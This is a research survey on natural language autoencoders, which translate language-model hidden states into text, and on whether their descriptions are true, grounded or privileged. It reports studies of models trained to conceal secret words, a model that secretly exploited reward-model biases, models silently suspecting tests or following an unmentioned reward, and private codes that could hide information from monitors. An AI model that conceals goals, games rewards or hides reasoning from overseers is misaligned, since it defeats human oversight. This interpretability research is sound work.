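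Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar in versions of Qwen3-8B trained to conceal a secret word. For six of the words, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given a state from an earlier layer. A later version of their verbalizer receives the states of 28 layers at once, but its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. They point out that training may not reward the verbalizer for describing information at other layers that doesn't help rebuild layer 24.

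### Paraphrase, translation and shuffling

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For instance, the first letters of the sentences might carry information while the sentences themselves meant nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points before passing them to the reconstructor. Translation would destroy a code based on first letters. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

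Two other rewrites did lower FVE substantially. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected both drops because the rewrites remove information. The second drop also means that contradictory claims help the reconstructor. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how. The source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they indicate a man's full name with an "-ell" sound near the end, which may be about all that can easily be read from the state.

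Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims and measured how much the error rose. On average, though not in every case, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones.

The rewriting tests can't detect a code based on the meanings of words. If descriptions always used "dogs" to stand for recipes, a French translation would contain "chiens", and the reconstructor could still rebuild the hidden state for a recipe.

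### Training on false descriptions

In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested whether an NLA could work with text of this kind. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with the released code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. For one NLA, they changed the warm-start instructions. Claude still had to identify the features that matter for predicting the next token, but then write related nonsense in which every statement was false. For example, Claude wrote of a workshop on Latin American textile art that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

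After both NLAs had finished training, Zhang and Turner ran them on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and compared each with the text, giving partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows for certain what is true of the state.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
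| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false warm start nearly caught up with the ordinary NLA in FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made its text very slightly more plausible but made the ordinary NLA's text much less plausible.

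Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. One is that a few true details are enough to rebuild the state. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last token of the text correctly. The final paragraph of a description is about this token. Earlier work had found that removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has little effect. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

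The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. Claude had to write nonsense related to the true features, so a text about exercise might get a false claim about a book on exercise. Someone who knows the pattern can recover the truth, as with the probe that always gives the wrong answer. Zhang and Turner also consider that the choice of falsehood could carry information no reader would notice.

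Both explanations can be right, but the result for the final paragraph makes the first hard to reject. If one paragraph alone gives a score of 0.67, the other two can add only about 0.03, whether they are true or false. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an NLA could work with falsehoods unrelated to the text.

Training does remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor. In another run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every summary by Claude, and the verbalizer dropped it in fewer than 100 of the 780 training steps. The sentence was the same for every state, so it used up part of the 150 tokens without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the state does help, so removing it would not reduce the squared error.

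Zhang and Turner warn that they tested one small, fairly old model with little data, and they say only that their results would cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs if those results scale. There is some reason to think that larger models do better. In Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of the claims about the text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those that named a person or thing and 24% of those that gave a detail. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA in the table.

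### More variance explained, more false claims

False claims are common in the descriptions produced by publicly available NLAs. Lek and colleagues used a language model to check descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic released for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it, and these claims made up 55% to 75% of the descriptions' tokens.

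The same descriptions were still informative. Given only a description, another judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. A description can get every name wrong and still show that the text is a biography in a certain style and that it stops in the middle of a surname.

Studies disagree about how training affects the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. Zhang and Turner saw it rise, and so did Lek and colleagues when they retrained NLAs on three open models. Lek and colleagues also combined false claims and writing defects into one index, whose correlation with FVE during training was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. But any two numbers that rise during training will be correlated, so this doesn't show that a better reconstruction requires more false claims.

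Lek and colleagues argue that squared error fails to reward some true information. Their example is a state that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is 1 bit of information. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the description.

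Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the state as "right". Most claims in the descriptions were still unsupported or contradicted with Flow-NLA, but the share was lower than with squared error: 72% versus 84% for Qwen2.5-7B, 61% versus 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 73% versus 81% for Apertus-8B. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap. The two methods' descriptions were about equally useful on average.

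Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones during the last 50 training steps, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward from the beginning, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

### Swapping in the description of another text

States at the same layer resemble one another, so even a description of an unrelated text can produce a reconstruction that looks good. If the mean of the unit-length states has a squared length of 0.5, two states picked at random have an average cosine similarity of 0.5. A reconstructor that produced a typical state regardless of the description would score about as well. To measure how much the score depends on the right description, one can shuffle the descriptions so that each state gets one written for another text.

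*Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a LessWrong post, took a verbalizer trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on all 28 layers. It compared the correct descriptions with this baseline of shuffled descriptions and with descriptions of random vectors. The correct descriptions beat those of random vectors at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the shuffled ones at layers 0, 1 and 27. They conveyed what states at those three layers are generally like but nothing detectable about the particular text. From layer 10 to layer 25, FVE was positive, and the true state was among the 10 of 500 candidates closest to the reconstruction in more than 40% of cases, compared with 2% by chance.

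For FVE, comparison with the mean state already does part of this work. If a reconstruction $\hat h$ comes from the description of an unrelated text, its expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat h\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|h - \bar h\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat h - \bar h\|^2$$

If the descriptions contained nothing about their own texts, the reconstruction error would be at least the variance of the states, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) couldn't be above zero. A positive FVE therefore shows that the descriptions contain something about their texts, but not whether this is more than the topic.

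Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 100, of which 40 lies between topics and 60 between texts on the same topic, and the reconstructor always produces the average of the states that fit a description. One NLA's descriptions give only the topic, so it scores 0.40. Another's also capture 30 of the remaining 60, so it scores 0.70. If descriptions are then swapped between texts on the same topic, the first NLA still scores 0.40. The second falls to 0.10 because its error is now 90, which is the 60 within the topic plus 30 for details that belong to another text.

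The details contributed an estimated 0.30, half the drop of 0.60 between matched and shuffled descriptions. The drop is twice as large because shuffling removes the right details and also adds details of the wrong text, which do as much harm as the right ones do good. Such a gap can therefore overstate what the details contribute.

Lek and colleagues use such a control for questions about the text. They pair each text with a very similar one that has a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measure how much more probability a judge gives the right answer when it reads the right description rather than the wrong one. The difference was about 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats, a probability ratio of roughly 3 to 11, within a few hundred training steps, so training does add specific information. Lek and colleagues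 also report the benefit of the right description separately from the harm of the wrong one, since either can widen the difference.

Because the final paragraph matters so much, another useful test would be to swap descriptions between texts that end in the same token. If FVE hardly fell, most of the score would come from naming that token.

Another test is to swap the models instead of the texts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions from another model's verbalizer. The swap worsens reconstruction about as much as undoing 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concludes that the released NLAs largely summarize their input, which would explain why a description of one model's state also works for another's.

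### Lower scores, better descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tests where they could tell what a description should contain. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. Within each model, test scores rose with FVE, although some gains were small. On the test that asks for properties of the source text, the Opus 4.6 NLA only went from 83% to 86%.

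As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, the comparison between models is hard to interpret because the models differ in more than their NLAs. FVE is also a share of each model's own variance, so the same share can represent very different amounts of information. By Shannon's formula, an unstructured state with 8,000 entries takes about 5,300 bits to reach an FVE of 0.60, while one with 3,584 entries takes 3,584 bits to reach 0.75.

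FVE can also rise while the descriptions become less useful, even within a single model. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Results on every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing the historical period of a book excerpt and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had to solve without writing out any steps. On other tests, such as revealing a secret word, the descriptions kept improving for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some useful information contributes little to reconstruction, and that further training replaces it with information that contributes more.

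### Putting an edited description back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also put reconstructions back into the model, using the couplet about the carrot. In the description of Opus 4.6's state at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors.

Adding the difference between these two vectors to the original state, with enough strength, stopped Opus 4.6 from ending the couplet with "rabbit". About half the time, it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. But replacing the state with the edited reconstruction, scaled to the original state's length, did not change the model's behaviour.

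The second test requires much more of the reconstruction. Adding a difference leaves the original state in place, including everything the description missed, and any mistake that appears in both reconstructions cancels out. A reconstruction that replaces the state has to supply everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction is too imprecise.

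The layer seems to be at least part of the answer. On Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, the replacement consistently made the model write "mouse". But one rhyme is a much narrower test than the loss on ordinary text, since a reconstruction could preserve the word "mouse" and little else.

### How much of a state is the model ready to say?

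Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a much lower figure for the share of a state that is "verbalizable", but they define this by what the model is disposed to say. For each token in the vocabulary, they compute how a small change in the state would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction per token, and they approximate each state as a sum of a few of these directions.

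In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions are typically active at once. They explain at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also obtained the model's representations of single concepts, using prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. A median of only 6% to 7% of the variance of these representations lay along the token directions.

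This small part largely determines what the model reports. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They then swapped the chosen item for another in the hidden state. Swapping along the small part of the concept vector put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of the same size along the remaining part, about 93% of the vector.

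These figures are consistent with an NLA explaining 60% to 80% of the variance. An NLA's description has up to several hundred tokens instead of about 25 separate words, and it can mention things the model represents but may have no tendency to talk about, such as the grammar of an unfinished sentence or the style of a document. The reconstructor can also infer the rest of the state from what usually accompanies the things described, instead of adding up fixed directions. Gurnee and colleagues add that their method only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably misses part of what the model could say.

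## Does the description state the information or only identify the state?

A text can contain enough information to rebuild a hidden state and still be wrong about that state. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction can't detect such errors. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) scores well if its description lets the reconstructor identify the right state, whether or not the description is true.

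They imagine a description with two clauses. One lists words on which the state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the list of words alone, even though someone studying the model cares about the explanation. In that case, deleting the explanation would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only if the new words happened to move the reconstructed vector.

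Šekrst and Geld's other example is a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first identifies the state as Texas, then answers Austin. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model arrived at Texas. Šekrst and Geld concede that a real hidden state would contain much more than Texas, so the two phrases wouldn't produce exactly the same vector.

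A description that copied the prompt exactly would be the extreme case of identifying the state without stating the information in it. The prompt determines the state, so a reconstructor could rebuild the state by running the original model on it, but a person who already had the prompt would learn nothing from the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this among the ways NLA training could go wrong. Their descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word, but they can't copy all of it, because they are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer than that.

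All of this shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description. How often the two come apart is a question for experiments.

### One wrong word in a good description

Picking one state out of a short list takes little information. About 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) are enough for 40 candidates, and about 10 bits for 1,000. A 150-token description could hold up to about 2,580 bits, so it could identify its state perfectly even if nearly all its other content were wrong.

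*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares how well descriptions state the information with how well they identify the state. It uses an NLA released for Qwen2.5-7B and one state from near the end of each of 40 chat conversations. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the true state is chosen. This test is generous because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the true state, which a human reader never sees.

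Each description was first compared with eight descriptions of states from other conversations. The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons. Another language model then changed a single claim in each description, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Against these altered versions, the originals won only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Falsifying two or four claims instead of one made little difference.

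An edited description identified its own state among all 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for an original, so the edits had not simply turned the descriptions into noise.

The geometry explains how both results can hold. The reconstruction already missed the true state by about 22°. Changing one token moved the reconstruction by 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle, the new error $\theta$ satisfies

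$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06°. The error therefore grows by 0.06°, and this is also the average that the paper measured for rivals with one false claim. The description of a different conversation raised the error by nearly 24°. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact raised it by 1.78° on average, about 30 times as much as a false claim did.

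The paper attributes the problem to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one target state and doesn't require the description to rule anything out. It suggests adding a term that rewards scoring a true description above a false one.

The figure of 60.2% is hard to interpret, however, because the "true" description in each comparison is the NLA's own, which the paper assumes is true. As the previous section explained, Lek and colleagues found that most claims in descriptions from released NLAs were false or unsupported. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect it to beat another false claim. Suppose only one in five of the altered claims was true to begin with. If those always won and the rest won half the time, the original descriptions would win 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a reconstructor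 that reliably does better with true claims, although the angles suggest the margin would be tiny.

There is also some sign that truth matters a little. When the researcher swapped single words without deliberately changing a claim, the original won between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time, depending on how the new word was chosen. The original won somewhat more often against rivals with a false claim, though the intervals overlap. All the claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model intends.

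### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a larger test of this kind on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The test starts from a normalised reconstruction score,

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

where $c_0$ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and the states of other texts. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction fits its own state no better than a random one, and 1 is perfect. If $c_0$ were 0.5, a cosine similarity of 0.92 would give 0.42/0.5 = 0.84, which is the score that the NLA achieved.

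Dingeto then took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions and flipped them one at a time to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold. The share of grounded claims was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The NLA's score was high even though hardly any of these claims individually made a detectable difference to it.

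These percentages are lower bounds, because the test easily misses real dependence. In a control where the state was known to encode a certain topic, the reconstruction score identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test were equally insensitive, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%. The angles in the previous experiment also suggest that the test misses small effects. An error that grows from 22° to 22.06° lowers the cosine similarity by about 0.0004, which is too little to cross any of the thresholds even though the difference could be consistent. Repetition in the descriptions can also hide dependence. If a description mentions a rabbit five times, flipping one mention leaves four for the reconstructor to use.

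Dingeto considers the gap between general meaning and specifics more reliable than the 2% result. After a correction for chance, probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the general meaning of the text with about 18%. The reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words.

This fits the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who tell users to read the descriptions for themes and be sceptical of individual details. They put more trust in a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. When they ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. However, neighbouring states have much in common, and the same verbalizer describes them all. It can therefore repeat the same mistake, so recurrence isn't independent confirmation.

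Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also call their reconstructor only a weak check on single claims, because the results of their deletion test, described in the previous section, were noisy. Šekrst and Geld doubt that the test has much to do with truth. Deleting a false claim lowered the reconstruction score more if the claim was related to the text. They argue that a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike, and that one would expect this difference if the score measured closeness to the right topic. They also note that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, though it should have fallen if the score had penalized them substantially.

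### False claims that help the reconstructor

Whether a claim is grounded and whether it is true are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The claim is correct and the reconstruction depends on it | The claim is wrong, but the reconstruction depends on its wording |
| **Not grounded** | The claim is correct, but flipping it makes no difference | The claim is wrong, and the score doesn't penalise it |

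The top right cell contains private codes, such as the use of "dogs" to stand for recipes in the previous section's example.

To look for such codes, Dingeto built a sandbox of small models and synthetic texts. Each text was a story or a marketplace scene, made by filling slots in a fixed template, so the correct description was known exactly. The NLAs reached normalised scores of 0.71 to 0.86, and private codes developed in all five runs with standard training. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones. One code used a slot whose value the model had not yet read. The state couldn't contain that value, so the pair was using the slot only as a channel between themselves.

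Testing the descriptions with a second reconstructor can expose a private code. Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions and repeated the flip test with it. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor were merely worse. The pattern was nearly the same with an independent reconstructor whose training texts used different sentences and slot order.

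It is less clear how much the released NLAs rely on codes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* had an outside model reword the descriptions while preserving their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle to another conversation's description, although one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%. But rewording can't reveal a code based on the meanings of words. Anurin's finding from the previous section is more relevant. One model's reconstructor can use another model's descriptions with some loss, which suggests that these NLAs communicate mostly in ordinary language, though the loss could partly reflect a private convention.

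### Is the information missing from the state or only from the text?

Dingeto distinguishes two causes of omissions and errors in a description. A storage gap means the state doesn't contain the information, while a readout gap means the state contains it but the verbalizer fails to convey it.

The sandbox showed both gaps. The verbalizer's statements about slots the model had not yet read were no better than chance, which is a storage gap. In the marketplace scenes, probes could read some other slots with 55% to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Much of the information in the state therefore never reached the text. Even a slot that probes could read perfectly appeared correctly in only 44% to 96% of descriptions, depending on the run.

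For the released NLA, Dingeto attributes the missing specifics mainly to storage, because probes recovered so few of them. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last state almost always determines the entire prompt, so strictly speaking, almost nothing about the input is absent. A failed probe shows only that the state has little information that kind of probe can use. The size of the storage gap therefore depends on the probe, and a stronger one could recover some of the missing specifics, which would then count as part of the readout gap.

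Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study instead of the NLA. Linear probes are trained alongside the model, which is rewarded for keeping chosen content easy to read. In the sandbox, new NLAs then stated practically all of this content correctly, the private codes disappeared, and the model's own loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The remedy worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New probes could read the chosen words almost perfectly, but a new NLA stated only 44% to 46% of the content correctly, compared with almost none without the extra training. Most of the storage gap had therefore closed, but a large readout gap remained. The method also requires a list of content in advance, and part of the appeal of an NLA is that it doesn't need one.

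A similar distinction helps to explain why the descriptions can become less useful as reconstruction improves, which Bazzani and Mossing observed in their NLAs for Qwen3-8B. They propose different explanations for different tests:

- **The state may not contain the information.** One test asks whether a misleading hint caused the model's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Another asks for the age group of a blog's author. After the first 100 training steps, neither score responded to further training or to improvements in the NLA.
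- **The training may not reward it.** This would explain the scores that fell later in training, for a book's historical period and for the method behind a maths answer.
- **The verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet.** Scores for revealing a secret word, or a concept that the researchers had injected into the state, kept rising for most of the training.

More training on the same objective should help with only the last of these problems. If the objective doesn't reward the information, more training can make things worse, as it did for the maths problems.

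One might try to change the objective by rewarding true claims. When Bazzani and Mossing did this briefly at the end of training, the only clear cost was that the NLA became worse at reporting injected concepts, but a longer period of such rewards made the descriptions vague. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* has a definition that helps to show why. If $\mu(c)$ is the fraction of states of which a claim $c$ is true, the informativeness of the claim is

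$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

A claim that is true of half of all states carries 1 bit of information, and one that is true of one state in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. "The model is processing text" is always true, so it carries 0 bits. A reward for truth alone favours claims like that, so the reward also needs to favour specific claims.

Rewarding grounded claims didn't work either. Dingeto tried two ways, and in both the verbalizer raised its reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, without increasing the share of grounded claims in the separate flip test.

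### Could one learn the same thing from the input?

A true, grounded description can still be redundant, because the reader usually has the input text as well. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that came before NLAs. It defines information as privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by using the model from outside.

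The first method, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a language model's prompt and lets the model complete a sentence about it. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains a language model to answer questions about the states at all positions of a text. Earlier studies had tested these methods with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same language model answered the question from the input text, with no access to any hidden state. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

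| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, reading the states gave no advantage. LIT beat the text baseline on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% for Llama), but it lost on others, such as which country a dish comes from (45% against 58%).

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input text from Llama's states, and had Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. This matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by reconstructing the input and answering from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, they made the two models' knowledge differ. When the verbalizer had facts that the model under study lacked, it often reported them. For example, if a state encodes little more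 than the name "Alice", the verbalizer may add the country it associates with her, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model under study had that information too.

Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, and they concede that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five of their tests of NLA descriptions. That baseline matters less for their purpose, which is to compare NLAs with one another.

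Bazzani and Mossing compared an NLA's descriptions with the input. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight states from random positions in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried for the question.

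Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either when it read only the text. The clues were in the text, as the data processing inequality requires, but Qwen3-8B couldn't use them when asked directly. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the descriptions contained more usable information for Qwen3-8B than the text did.

Giving the text to Opus 4.8 is a better way to learn about the author. The descriptions may still be valuable for learning about Qwen3-8B, because they suggest that the model had inferred something that its output doesn't include, which Opus 4.8's opinion of the author can't show. But the verbalizer is a copy of Qwen3-8B with extra training, which may have made it better at drawing such conclusions from clues in the state. A useful control would be to train another copy a comparable amount on the texts themselves.

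### Secrets that the prompt doesn't contain

The best evidence for privileged information comes from facts that neither the input nor the verbalizer's own weights could supply. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that had learned, through extra training, to conceal a secret word. There were 20 such models for each of four original models. They gave the same prompt to a secret-keeping model and its original, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and had the original model's NLA describe the difference:

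$$\Delta = h_{\text{secret}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's knowledge can explain this result, because the prompt was the same for both models and the NLA came from the original model, which had never learned the secret. The most useful positions came before the user's part of the prompt, and the secret-keeping model didn't have to write any tokens.

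NLAs train on whole states, so it wasn't obvious that they could describe a difference between states. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with word analogies, combining states according to the pattern "king − man + woman". At the best position, the description named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases. The rate was 77% to 82% among analogies where the state for the third word alone never led to the fourth.

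A secret word is an easy target, however, because the training concentrates on a single concept. The NLAs did less well at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned through training on bad advice. They beat a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but not the best existing methods for comparing two models.

The audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. They gave an auditing agent the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit a reward model's biases. Without access to the training data, the agent could discover this with an NLA, but not reliably with a sparse autoencoder. But the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained this information. It might have produced its description from those weights rather than from the hidden state, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. An NLA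 at a later layer didn't mention reward models, which is some evidence against this, because a verbalizer relying only on its weights could have mentioned them at any layer.

For some questions, hidden states seem to add nothing to the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several methods of reading hidden states, including NLAs, were no better than using the transcript alone to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

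### Naming a state and knowing what it does

For Šekrst and Geld, an explanation has to identify the role the state plays in producing the output, so a description that is only true and privileged would not be enough. The way to test this is to change the state. In the Dallas example, earlier researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The experiment could have refuted the explanation if it had been wrong.

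In one intervention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a formula in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the state. The model gave odd numbers much more often. This is stronger evidence than changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet, because the edited description didn't contain the new answer.

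Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice but argue that it need not be a belief about the reward. A representation of the instructions in the prompt would respond to the edit in the same way. They raise the same objection to the claim that NLAs reveal when a model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never expressed that suspicion. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. A state that represented only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark could produce all of these results.

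The objection to the word "belief" is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it less cautiously, as turning Claude's thoughts into text.

Šekrst and Geld also think that the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses works best for claims about ordinary behaviour, which researchers can check in other ways. They think people need the advice more for claims about hidden goals, but there may be nothing to check those claims against. This is too pessimistic for some cases. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a foreign speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look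 for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Nobody had known the cause before then, and the evidence for it didn't depend on the NLA.

A decoding method can also include an intervention. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, note that when a language model describes a state freely, familiar word associations can override the information in the state. Their method generates candidate phrases from the input and a list of single words that the state makes likely. It then derives a vector for each phrase and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the state. Because each phrase has its own vector, they could also swap one concept for another inside the model, and when they did, the model's answers shifted towards those that the new concept implied.

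In one example, a model answered "Noor is the youngest" both to a consistent puzzle and to one that contradicted itself. The method found "youngest person" in the state for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" in the state for the contradictory one. But across 2,400 prompts and five models, the phrase Gong and colleagues were looking for was among the ten highest-ranked readings in only 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on how they obtained the list of single words. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, so most of the failures occurred because the method never proposed the phrase.
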